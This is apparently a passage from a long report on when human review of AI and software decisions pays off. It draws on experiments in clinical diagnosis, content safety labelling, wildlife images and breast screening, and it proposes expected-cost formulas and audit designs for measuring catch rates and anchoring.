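Suppose the committee's answer replaces Sonnet's on every item. The value of review before its own cost depends on the catches, ek, and the wrongful overrides, (1 − e)w. A modeller who knows only the average accuracies and assumes independent errors will set the catch rate to 62.5% and the wrongful override rate to 37.5%. Per 100 items, this gives

- catches: 34.7 × 0.625 = 21.7
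- wrongful overrides: 65.3 × 0.375 = 24.5

The unaided data give 12.7 catches and 15.5 wrongful overrides directly. For raters who saw Sonnet's candidate answers, the catch rate was 20.6%. The wrongful override rate was 15.5/65.3, or 23.7%, without help, and accuracy on the items Sonnet got right rose by 7.3 points with it, which leaves 16.4%. Per 100 items, the aided committees therefore made

- catches: 34.7 × 0.206 = 7.1
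- wrongful overrides: 65.3 × 0.164 = 10.7

If both kinds of error are weighted equally, the value of review is catches minus wrongful overrides. This is −2.8 both under independence and in the unaided data, because shared errors cancel when the reviewer's decision is final. It is −3.6 when raters can see the candidate answers. In all three cases, replacing Sonnet's answers with the committee's would make the decisions worse, even if the raters were unpaid.

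The results differ when a missed machine error costs more than a wrongful override. The example here uses a cost of five units for a missed error and one for a wrongful override, an illustrative ratio that doesn't come from the study.

| Source of the rates | Catches per 100 items | Wrongful overrides per 100 items | Value at equal costs | Value if a missed error costs five times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
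| Average accuracies, assuming independence | 21.7 | 24.5 | −2.8 | 5 × 21.7 − 24.5 = 84 |
| Unaided raters | 12.7 | 15.5 | −2.8 | 5 × 12.7 − 15.5 = 48 |
| Raters who saw Sonnet's candidate answers | 7.1 | 10.7 | −3.6 | 5 × 7.1 − 10.7 = 25 |

The independence assumption overstates the value of unaided review by three quarters and that of aided review by a factor of more than three. Review still has some value in every row. Excluding the raters' pay, it breaks even when a missed error costs 1.1 times as much as a wrongful override under independence, 1.2 times with the unaided rates and 1.5 times with the aided rates.

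A single cost ratio for all items is a simplification. Failing to catch a dangerous robot instruction that the model approved could injure someone, whereas failing to catch a mistaken refusal only stops a harmless task.

Gemini's smaller questions had a different effect. Gemini was right on 63.4% of items. Per 100 items, unaided committees made 13.2 catches and 14.2 wrongful overrides, while aided ones made about 8.0 and 6.9. If a missed error and a wrongful override cost the same, the help turned a loss of 1.0 into a gain of 1.1. If a missed error costs five times as much, the help reduced the value of review from 52 to 33. Unaided review is worth more once that ratio exceeds about 1.4. An organisation that judged this kind of help by overall accuracy would adopt it even if missed errors were costly enough to make that a mistake.

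### Choosing between the two answers

If someone could pick the correct answer on every item where either the committee or Sonnet had it, accuracy would rise from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. The 12.7-point gain comes from the items that only the committee got right.

Shi and colleagues tried to capture this gain with routers, rules that choose between the two answers, mostly by how confident each side is. A router improves on the model only if it picks the committee more often when only the committee is right than when only the model is right. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing. Even when they chose the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source.

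Some routers helped a little. Across all held-out items, the best rule for choosing between Sonnet and unaided committees was right 68.0% of the time, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone and 79.1% for a perfect choice between them on every item. One rule for Gemini sent only 54 of 3,163 items to people and captured 15 of the 418 available corrections.

The models were often consistently wrong. Shi and colleagues measured Sonnet's consistency by sampling five answers to each item. On unsafe robot tasks, all five answers agreed on the wrong decision in 39 cases that the committee got right, so a router that relied on consistency kept Sonnet's wrong answers. Across the three datasets about unsafe actions and deception, this router and another that read only the question both missed about 59% of the available human corrections. On the other five datasets, they both missed 3% or 4%.

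Routing and assistance can also interfere with each other. Sonnet's confidence on the insider trading report was low enough for a router to send the item to human reviewers. The unaided committee would then have corrected Sonnet's error, but the aided committee would have repeated it.

### When people know the machine has deferred

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) was apparently the first paper to directly test the assumption in learning-to-defer models that people judge a deferred case like any other. The study used photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti, which wind and heat often trigger when no animal is there. Software decided whether each photograph contained an animal and deferred about 1% to a person.

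The researchers showed 80 deferred photographs to 198 online participants. With each photograph, participants saw no message, a notice that the software had deferred, the software's prediction, or both the notice and the prediction. Each participant judged 20 photographs under each condition.

The 80 photographs were a balanced sample, with equal numbers of animals the software had found, animals it had missed, empty scenes it had recognised and empty scenes it had mistaken for animals. The software was therefore right on half of them. Balancing the sample provided enough errors to measure the catch rate well, but it understated the software's accuracy, which was 57.7% on all the photographs it deferred from the test set.

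When participants didn't see the prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs the software got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong, the latter no better than chance. The catch rate was therefore 50.5% and the wrongful override rate 33.7%. Replacing the software's answers with the participants' would raise accuracy by 8.4 percentage points in the balanced sample. In the ordinary mix of deferred photographs, the same rates would produce 21.4 catches and 19.4 wrongful overrides per 100 photographs, a gain of about 2 percentage points.

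A modeller with only average figures would expect a much larger gain, of 38 points on the deferred photographs, because volunteers who had labelled the photographs earlier were individually right about 96% of the time. The volunteers' greater experience and the difficulty of the deferred photographs may each explain some of the difference.

Seeing a wrong prediction without the deferral notice reduced accuracy to 41.9%, 8.7 points lower than with no message. A correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points. On these figures, showing the prediction would help only if the software were right on more than 63% of the photographs it deferred. Wrong predictions could change more answers because participants already agreed with most of the correct ones.

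The participants had some reason to trust the software. In the practice round, it was right on nine of ten photographs, and nobody told them that all 80 photographs in the main task were deferred ones.

The notice alone had the opposite effect. Participants were right on 61.9% of photographs when told only that the software had deferred, and on 58.4% when told nothing. Bondi and colleagues thought that people may have concentrated more because they inferred that the photographs were hard, but they didn't record how long people took. They also doubted that the results would hold for other tasks or for experts. The experiment is good evidence that people's accuracy on deferred cases can change in either direction, but weaker evidence of how much it will change in other settings.

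### How a lower catch rate moves the threshold

A lower catch rate raises the machine error rate at which review starts to pay. With separate costs for the two kinds of error, review pays when

e > (L_w w + r)/(L_m k + L_w w)

Suppose a missed error costs $100, a wrongful override $20 and a committee's review $8. A missed error then costs five times as much as a wrongful override, the same ratio as in the illustration. The table uses the rates for Sonnet and the committees, where e is 34.7%.

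| Source of the rates | Review pays if the machine error rate exceeds | Value per item after the cost of review |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracies, assuming independence | 22% | 8.80 dollars |
| Unaided raters | 31% | 1.60 dollars |
| Raters who saw Sonnet's candidate answers | 47% | −3.00 dollars |

An organisation that relied on the average accuracies would approve aided review and lose 3 dollars on every item. It would be right to approve unaided review, but would expect it to be worth more than five times its actual value.

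These thresholds depend on k and w staying fixed as the machine error rate changes, but either may differ for a more accurate model. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that were difficult for the models, and rejected several on which a model was right about 96% of the time.

If the machine error rate is already known, it may be easier to calculate the lowest catch rate that makes review worthwhile. When all errors cost the same, that is

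lowest worthwhile k = [(1 − e)w + r/L]/e

In the original claims example, the software is wrong on 10% of claims, an error costs 500 dollars and a review costs 8 dollars.

| Wrongful override rate | Lowest worthwhile catch rate |
|---|---|
| 8% | 88% |
| 4% | 52% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 0% | 16% |

Review can therefore be worthwhile despite a low catch rate if the caseworker rarely overturns a correct decision. A caseworker who caught only 20.6% of the software's errors would still be worth $2.30 per claim as a pure check, though this is far less than the $38 calculated earlier for independent errors. The same caseworker would lose the agency money if they made the final decision and had a wrongful override rate of 1%.

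Review can also be worthwhile for one kind of machine output and not for another. On household robot tasks with fully specified objects and actions, excluding the longest tasks, committees refused 48 unsafe tasks and 15 safe ones that Sonnet had accepted. Reviewing only the tasks Sonnet accepted would therefore have corrected about three times as many decisions as it spoiled. Among the tasks Sonnet refused, the committees rightly accepted one and wrongly accepted two, so reviewing those would not have helped.

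On reports of insider trading, review helped only when Sonnet had called a report deceptive. Among those reports, committees correctly cleared 31 honest ones and wrongly cleared four deceptive ones. When Sonnet called a report honest, they corrected no errors and introduced two. Shi and colleagues found both patterns by looking through the results afterwards, so an organisation should confirm such a pattern on new cases before it stops reviewing the rest.

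### Teams compared with the better party alone

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, show how often human involvement improves on the machine alone. They usually compare a person working with an AI against whichever of the two does better alone. The difference in average performance is expressed in standard deviations, as Hedges' g. If the AI does better alone in a yes-or-no task, a negative g means the team made more wrongful overrides than catches.

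Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published the best-known meta-analysis in 2024. It covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the second result varied with which was stronger. Teams beat the person by 0.46 when the person was stronger, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall shortfall against the better of the two disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023.

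Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. Across 420 papers, human-AI teams outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone, and in those the teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without outliers. Teams tended to do better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, which suggests that having a person recheck everything is a poor use of their time. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this pattern may have other causes and that their checks of the agents' work were small.

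A negative g isn't enough to decide whether an organisation should pay for review, because the experiments mostly score average performance, which gives a missed error and a wrongful override the same weight. Review by committees that saw Sonnet's candidate answers would have lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, but it still had a positive value, before subtracting the raters' pay, when a missed error cost five times as much as a wrongful override. To make this calculation for its own cases, an organisation would need a catch rate, which none of these averages gives.

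Evidence from medicine points the same way but is less precise. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, reviewed ten studies of clinicians working with language models. In the studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model did not always do better than the model did. Only two studies could be pooled to compare diagnostic accuracy with that of clinicians alone, and the estimated effect ranged from a large loss to a very large gain. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI could improve clinicians' performance, but that the team rarely outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

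A person and a language model can do better together than either does without the other. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managed stock with advice from a language model and a conventional optimisation program. Their average score was about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives, either the person using the program without the model or the model using the program without the person.

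The design of the experiments may also explain some of the disappointing results. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The estimated g was 0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it, though both estimates were uncertain. When the AI also explained its answers, the gap was wider, with estimates of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. People who never learn when the AI was wrong can hardly work out which explanations to trust. But none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the analysis could not establish that feedback caused the difference.

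## Review procedures meant to keep judgements independent

In the study by Shi and colleagues, committees that saw a model's candidate answers caught about a fifth of its errors, while committees that worked alone caught more than a third. An organisation that wants the higher catch rate can try to keep the model's output from influencing its reviewers. The table lists the main ways to do this, with k for the catch rate and w for the wrongful override rate.

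| Procedure | What the reviewer sees | Intended effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first | The output, after recording an answer | Higher k, with w still low | Time for a second look |
| Withholding doubtful outputs | Only outputs that are probably right | Higher k on the doubtful cases | Lost help where a withheld output was right |
| Changing the record or display | The output, with a mark, a label or a promise to delete it | Higher k | Little time, but possibly the record |
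| Blind review | No output | k back at its unaided level | Higher w, or a third person to settle disagreements |

### Recording an answer before seeing the output

In one cognitive forcing technique, reviewers give their own answer before they see the machine's. They have to look at the evidence and can't simply adopt the machine's answer. They may revise after seeing it, so they should still benefit when the machine is correct.

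Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, compared two review procedures with 48 physicians and final-year medical students, more than a third of whom were students. Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw an AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half listened and answered, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but they edited its answers so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

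Every output in the last block was wrong, so accuracy there is the share of errors participants caught. Those who saw the AI's answer first caught 64.6%, and those who answered first caught 52.1%, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Scores varied so much within each group that the gap could be due to chance (the published figures imply a plausible range of about −2 to 27 points). But there was no sign that answering first helped.

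From the second block on, the participants who answered first could have done better by ignoring the AI, because their unaided first answers were more accurate than answers given with its help. Their first answers were about equally accurate in all four blocks, yet their confidence in them fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96% led physicians to question themselves instead of the AI. That would be reasonable given what they knew. Someone who is right on 80% of recordings and believes that the AI is right on 96% should expect the AI to be right in about six of every seven disagreements. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the AI's falling reliability unprompted, and 18 did when asked directly.

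Participants who answered first ended up no further from the wrong outputs than the others did, so the order of presentation probably mattered less than their belief in the AI's accuracy. The last block is hard to interpret, however, because the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as a further sign of malfunction.

An agency can get more from having caseworkers judge a case before they see the software's output if it doesn't let them withdraw their first answer. For example, the software could compare a caseworker's first answer with its own and send any disagreement to a colleague. A caseworker who was right when the software was wrong could then no longer drop the correct answer after seeing the output. However, the agency has to pay the colleague, who may still side with the software.

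### When the machine sees the reviewer's answer

A reviewer can also influence a language model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 physicians diagnose up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, the model analysed the case before the physician answered. In the other, physicians wrote their own diagnoses, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. The model had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's view.

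The model's judgement was often not independent when it had already seen a physician's. Everett and colleagues sampled 29 cases in which the model had seen the diagnoses and 29 in which it had not. The model's list included all three diagnoses that a physician had given when working alone in 48% of cases when it had seen them and in 3% when it had not. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

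A physician whose three diagnoses are all wrong may therefore see them again in what looks like a second opinion. This raises the joint failure rate even if the physician's own judgement was fully independent. The overlap doesn't prove that the model made more errors, since it listed five diagnoses and could still have included the right one. The simplest remedy is to give the model the case without the physician's answer and compare the two answers afterwards. A few participants may have done part of this when they forgot to paste in their answers.

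The order made little difference to average scores, which were 85% when physicians saw the model's analysis first and 82% when they judged first. Physicians working without the model scored 75%. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who judged first. Judging first took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half once the researchers excluded participants who hadn't followed the instructions.

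The model alone averaged 87%, so these scores mostly reflect what happened when its advice was good and are weak evidence about the catch rate. Among the physicians who judged first, seeing the model's analysis improved the final diagnosis or next steps in 52 of 146 cases and made them worse in 12.

### Withholding the doubtful outputs

A system can hide outputs that are likely to be wrong and tell the reviewer that it has deferred. Reviewers should then do as well on those cases as they would alone, and still have the system's help on the rest. In Bondi and colleagues' experiment with wildlife photographs, telling people that the system had deferred, without showing them its prediction, even made them slightly more accurate.

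*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) found a less favourable result when the system hid only part of its output. The study asked 259 clinicians how to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease), and each condition has its own treatment. An AI gave a separate score for each condition. After three cases without the AI, each clinician judged six with it. One group saw every score. For the other group, the system withheld the wrong scores and displayed a message that the model "defers to you", but still showed the rest.

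The table covers the conditions the AI scored incorrectly, plus a few correct scores that the researchers withheld to make the system less perfect. Its first row is therefore close to a catch rate.

| | No AI | Score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

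Withholding the scores prevented the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. If missing a needed treatment does much more harm than giving an unneeded one, as Jabbour and colleagues think it may for these patients, the recovery in accuracy greatly overstates the benefit of withholding the scores.

Clinicians may have read the missing score as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. They may also have thought more readily of the conditions whose scores they could see. All of them had ticked a box confirming that a withheld score was not evidence for or against the condition, so a one-time explanation was evidently not enough. The share of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher with the AI than without it among clinicians who had never used decision support at work, and 2 points higher among those who had. This comparison is exploratory, and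 the two groups differed in age and profession.

Withholding scores would probably work less well in practice than in the trial, where the researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which scores to hide. A real system has to rely on its own confidence, so it will show some confident errors and hide some correct answers. Hiding all of a patient's scores whenever the system withholds one might keep clinicians from inferring anything from a missing score, but the trial didn't test this.

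### Changing the record or the display

A radiologist who overrules an AI may worry about how the disagreement would look in court. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) tested whether promising not to keep the AI's result in the patient's file helps. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart. They had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they saw results that the researchers had invented but presented as the output of real programs.

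In one of those sessions, the researchers said they would delete the AI's results, and in two they said they would keep them. In the last session, a box also marked the suspicious area whenever the AI called an X-ray abnormal. The results were wrong for 12 X-rays: four with a cancer that the AI had supposedly missed and eight with a false alarm. The table shows the catch rates for five of the radiologists. The researchers excluded the sixth, who had not fully believed the cover story.

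| Session | Catch rate for missed cancers | Catch rate for false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 97% | 49% |
| Result kept | 67% | 14% |
| Result deleted | 73% | 20% |
| Result kept, suspicious area marked | 79% | 20% |

Neither change brought the catch rate close to its level without AI. Promising to delete the result raised it by about six points for both kinds of error, though only the gain for false alarms was statistically significant. The catch rate for missed cancers rose by 12 points when boxes marked suspicious areas, even though those X-rays had no boxes. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved radiologists effort on other images and left them more attention for the unmarked ones. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice could also explain the gain. The rates for missed cancers come from only 20 readings per session, so 12 points is two or three readings.

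Deleting the outputs also prevents an organisation from calculating its reviewers' catch rate, because it has no record of the machine's answers. It could keep a separate log, but reviewers who knew about the log might behave as if the result were still in the file.

Another easy change is to tell reviewers where an opinion came from. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) showed four radiologists the mammograms of 220 women, already marked by a first reader. They randomized whether the marks came from an AI or a radiologist, and whether the second reader knew which. Second readers corrected a first-reader error in 19.1% of cases when they knew the source and 13.6% when they didn't. The odds of correcting an equally wrong first opinion were about twice as high when that opinion came from the AI rather than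 a radiologist.

The catch rate was still low. Across both sources, second readers found 20 of the 52 cancers the first reader missed and dismissed 193 of 394 false alarms. They overturned about 5% of correct opinions. The experiment had no condition in which these readers saw unmarked images, so it can't show how many errors the marks caused them to miss. An AI label also doesn't always make people more critical. The Greek teachers in Goulas and colleagues' experiment corrected overly harsh grades less fully when they thought the grades came from an AI.

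### Blind double reading of mammograms

Breast screening provides evidence from routine practice on a much larger scale. In many European programmes, two people read each mammogram, and the second may or may not see the first one's decision. The first reader's decision corresponds to the machine's output.

From 2009 to 2011, a Dutch breast screening programme alternated each month between hiding the first reader's decision from the second reader and showing it, then compared the results for 87,487 mammograms. It recalled every woman whom either reader wanted to recall. The programme found 83% of cancers when the second reader worked blind and 76% when the second reader knew the first decision. For every 1,000 women screened, blind reading would find about 0.9 more cancers and lead to 4.4 more recalls, which is about four false recalls for each additional cancer. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues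 (2021) note in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* that blind reading also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue.

Cooper and colleagues studied 1.1 million women in England, where other readers settle disagreements. For about a third of the women, the second reader was blinded to the first reader's decision. When the first reader recalled a woman at her first screening, unblinded second readers agreed 74.7% of the time and blinded ones agreed 69.8% of the time. When the first reader did not recall her, the second reader recalled her about 2.3% of the time, whether blinded or not.

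In England, blind reading was associated with fewer recalls than non-blind reading (3.96% of women versus 4.16%). A higher share of recalled women had cancer (22.1% versus 20.6%), and the share of cancers found was almost the same. Recalls rose in the Netherlands but fell in England because the two programmes handled disagreements differently. The Dutch programme recalled a woman whenever the readers disagreed, so readers who judged more independently produced more recalls. In England, a disagreement led to another review, so a second reader who copied a false alarm would usually bypass that step and send a healthy woman for tests.

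The two studies differ on which decisions the second readers copied. In the Dutch programme, a first reader's recall was final, so the extra cancers should have come from women the first reader had not recalled. The English data show no influence in those cases. The English comparison is weaker evidence because the screening centres mostly chose one method or the other. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded, which suggests that the centres differed in other ways.

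*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (2018) reports that, among 99,013 women, blinded second readers raised the number of cancers found from 616 to 698 and the number of false recalls from 2,312 to 2,842. Each additional cancer found therefore required about 1,200 extra readings and came with between six and seven additional false recalls.

### An AI as the blind second reader

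Replacing the second human reader with an AI keeps the two readings independent and saves much of the cost. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this on the past mammograms of 45,602 women from two London centres. They combined the first reader's original decision with that of an AI system from Google, so neither could have influenced the other. Pairs of experienced readers then settled the cases that needed arbitration under each centre's rules.

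Final accuracy was about the same as with two human readers. Human screen readings fell by 46% and arbitrations rose by 53%, for an estimated 40% saving in reading time. Results may differ in other programmes. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026), a meta-analysis covering more than a million examinations, found that using AI as an independent reader halved routine readings, but the change in recalls ranged from a 20% fall to a 90% rise, depending on how often people and AI disagreed and how the programme settled disagreements.

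Warren and colleagues followed the women for more than three years, so they could also count cancers that screening had missed. The table shows how many cancers the first reader or the AI flagged, and how many remained flagged after arbitration. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| When the cancer came to light | Flagged before arbitration | Flagged after arbitration | Flags that arbitrators rejected |
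|---|---|---|---|
| At that screening | 99.1% | 92.3% | 7% |
| Between screenings | 32.4% | 8.8% | 73% |
| At the next screening | 34.0% | 8.1% | 76% |

The earlier calculations for the claims example assumed that a third person settles 10% of disagreements wrongly. The arbitrators did slightly better than that for cancers found at the original screening, but they rejected about three quarters of the correct flags for cancers found later. An agency that estimates the error rate from ordinary disagreements may therefore greatly underestimate it for difficult ones.

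Some of these rejections were understandable. The arbitrators overruled the AI's correct recall of 84 cancers whose location was known, but in 36 of these the AI had not marked the right place. Some of the cancers found later may also have been barely visible on the earlier mammogram.

Arbitrators had different instructions in a newer study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026). The ordinary readers could not see the AI's output. If they decided against a recall but the AI had flagged the case, two or three senior readers arbitrated by looking again at the areas the AI had marked. They were told to recall women even for subtle signs of cancer. With these instructions, arbitrators should reject fewer correct flags, but they will also let more false alarms through.

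### What hiding the output gives up

Hiding the machine's output protects the catch rate, but it also takes away correct outputs that would have stopped the reviewer from making a mistake. Let k₀ and w₀ be the catch rate and wrongful override rate with the output hidden, and k₁ and w₁ the same rates with it shown. If the reviewer has the final say, hiding the output is better when

L_m e(k₀ − k₁) > L_w (1 − e)(w₀ − w₁)

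The left side is the value of the extra catches, and the right side is the cost of the extra wrongful overrides. Suppose that showing the software's decision to the caseworker in the claims example lowers the catch rate from 92% to 70% and the wrongful override rate from 8% to 2%. Out of 1,000 claims, hiding the decision catches 22 more errors but adds 54 wrongful overrides, so it is worthwhile only if a missed error costs more than about 2.5 times as much as a wrongful override. If the software were wrong on 2% of claims instead of 10%, and the other rates stayed the same, a missed error would have to cost more than 13 times as much.

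If the reviewer is purely a check, wrongful overrides never take effect, so the right side is zero. Any procedure that raises the catch rate improves the decisions in that case.

The gains from showing the output can be large. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports that clinicians included the right diagnosis of a kidney problem among their top three in 57.5% of cases with a language model's help and 37.2% without it. Wrong advice rarely turned a correct answer into an incorrect one, so hiding the advice would have prevented a few errors but lowered accuracy by about 20 points. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one party handed the case to the other.

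An organisation can also hide the output from the reviewer and still use it, by sending cases where the two disagree to a third person. The table compares the options for the claims example, assuming independent errors and the same costs and third-person error rate as before.

| Arrangement | Software errors that remain, per 1,000 claims | New errors | Total | Value per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
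| Output shown, caseworker decides | 30 | 18 | 48 | 18 dollars |
| Output hidden, caseworker decides | 8 | 72 | 80 | 2 dollars |
| Output hidden, third person settles disagreements | 17 | 7 | 24 | 28 dollars |

On these assumptions, blind review is the worst choice if the caseworker has the final say and the best if someone else settles disagreements. That person has to see both answers, so anchoring could return. Hiding which answer came from the software might reduce this anchoring, but it would also remove information about which answer is more reliable.

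Pranav Rajpurkar proposed a compromise, reported in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. The AI would decide the cases it is confident about, and clinicians would decide the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they are unsure. Clinicians with a firm, correct answer would then never see a wrong output that might change their minds. But the proposal depends on people knowing when they are unsure, and the overconfident fact-checkers in Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's experiment would often not have asked for help.

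### Errors that remain under blind review

Hiding the output can at best restore the catch rate that reviewers achieve alone. Errors caused by shared difficulty remain, because a faint tumour or a misleading payslip is just as hard to interpret with the output hidden.

In Alberdi and colleagues' mammogram experiment, readers may have lost 18 points of catch rate by seeing the detection tool's output, and they lost another 33 because the cancers the tool missed were harder to detect. Hiding the output could have recovered at most the first 18 points.

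Shared errors also weaken blind review with a third person, the best arrangement in the claims example. At a phi of 0.4, it leaves about twice as many wrong decisions as it would with independent errors, and most of them are mistakes that the caseworker and the software share. Sending every claim to the third person would expose these errors, but someone who has only the same payslip may well misread it too.

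To catch more errors, a reviewer needs evidence that the machine lacks, such as information from a phone call to the employer. But that evidence can also mislead the reviewer. In Warren and colleagues' study, arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 cancers that it had correctly flagged for recall. Earlier mammograms were available in 70 of those cases, and in about two thirds of the 70, the arbitrators said the earlier images had changed their decision.

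## Measuring shared errors and anchoring before relying on review

An organisation has to measure its own catch rate rather than take one from someone else's experiment, because the rate depends on its cases, reviewers and software. Reviewers and the software first judge the same cases separately. Reviewers then judge the cases with the software's output in view. The organisation puts the rates from both rounds into the expected-cost model, separately for each type of case.

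### A paired record of separate decisions

In October 2026, Amoei and colleagues proposed an audit of this kind for hospitals that want to give clinicians a language model. Clinicians record a diagnosis and a plan before seeing the model's answer. Evaluators run a fixed version of the model on the same information, then score the clinicians and the model against a reference standard chosen in advance. Every case falls into one of four cells. The table shows the proposal's invented example of 1,000 cases.

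| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

The clinicians err on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%, so independent errors would coincide on 0.71% of cases. In the example they coincide on 1.5%, about twice as often, although phi is only 0.10. The same table gives the catch rate and the wrongful override rate used in the value formula. The clinicians catch 60 of the model's 75 errors, or 80%, where independence would predict 90.5%. They are wrong on 80 of the 925 cases that the model gets right, or 8.6%.

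The audit needs reference answers that don't share the reviewers' mistakes, and reviewers need any private information they would have at work. As far as Amoei and colleagues know, nobody has yet published such a table for clinicians and a fixed language model on a hospital's own cases.

### Why rare joint failures need large samples

Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital could reject a model if the joint failure rate is more than 1.2 times the rate expected if failures were independent. In the example, that limit is 0.86%, and the model fails because the whole plausible range for the observed rate, 0.9% to 2.5%, is above it. If the range had included the limit, the hospital would have had to check more cases or restrict where it used the model.

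This test is very hard to pass. At the example's error rates, even a clinician and a model with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

Chance typically moves a count of rare events up or down by roughly its square root. If errors are independent, an audit of 1,000 cases should find about 7.1 joint failures, plus or minus 2.7. The limit is 8.6, only 1.4 higher, so the audit would have to find no more than two joint failures to show that the true rate is below the limit. With 20,000 cases, the expected number is 142, plus or minus 12, and the limit is 171, so the audit can find up to 145 and still pass. If the clinician's and the model's errors are independent, an audit would need about 41,000 cases to pass nine times out of ten. If each made half as many errors, joint failures would be a quarter as common and the audit would need about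 four times as many cases.

Serious harm is rarer still, and Amoei and colleagues recommend a separate, stricter limit for it. They note that if a serious outcome affects 1% of cases, an audit of 1,000 cases will contain about ten of them. Ten cases are enough to notice a problem but too few to measure it precisely.

Failing this test means that a hospital can't assume independence, but it doesn't show that review is worthless. With the costs from the claims example (500 dollars per error and 8 dollars per review), review by the clinician in the table would be worth 22 dollars per case as a pure check, compared with 26 dollars under independence. To decide whether to pay for review, a hospital mainly needs the catch rate, and 75 model errors are enough to place it between roughly 70% and 87%.

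The value of a reviewer with the final say is harder to estimate because it depends on a small difference between two larger numbers. In the original claims example, the caseworker makes 92 catches and 72 wrongful overrides per 1,000 claims, and each review is worth 2 dollars. Chance could easily move the difference between those counts up or down by 25, so a 1,000-case audit could put the value of a review anywhere from a loss of 10.50 dollars to a gain of 14.50. If the same caseworker were a pure check, the range would be a gain of 29 to 47 dollars, so review would clearly pay.

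An agency that already knows the right answers to many old claims can measure the catch rate by giving caseworkers 100 claims that the software got wrong, mixed with several hundred others. If the software errs on 1% of claims, a random sample would need about 10,000 claims to include as many errors. But the agency knows only about errors that someone found, perhaps through an appeal. The test leaves out errors that everyone missed, so it will probably overstate the catch rate.

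### Repeating the test with the output shown

Amoei and colleagues also want hospitals to repeat the audit with clinicians using the model, because answers given separately show only what clinician and model could achieve together. The cleanest way to do this is to give each case to two reviewers and choose at random which one sees the model's output. Both groups then review the same cases that the model got wrong, so any drop in the catch rate among reviewers who see the output measures the effect of seeing it.

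This comparison needs more cases than the first round. Suppose showing the output lowers the catch rate on the 75 model errors from 80% to 64%. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 30 points, so the hospital would know that exposure does some harm but very little about how much.

Reviewers in this round should see outputs with the usual error rate, at their usual pace, since too many errors could make them suspicious.

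### Putting both rates into the model

Averages can lead an agency to choose the wrong procedure even if it has measured every rate correctly. Suppose that employees make 80% of claims and self-employed people make the rest. The table gives invented audit results for each group, with the usual costs and the caseworker making the final decision.

| | Employees | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Software error rate | 4% | 30% |
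| Catch rate, output hidden | 90% | 80% |
| Catch rate, output shown | 70% | 50% |
| Wrongful override rate, output hidden | 6% | 10% |
| Wrongful override rate, output shown | 1% | 4% |
| Value per review, output hidden | −19 dollars | 77 dollars |
| Value per review, output shown | 1 dollar | 53 dollars |

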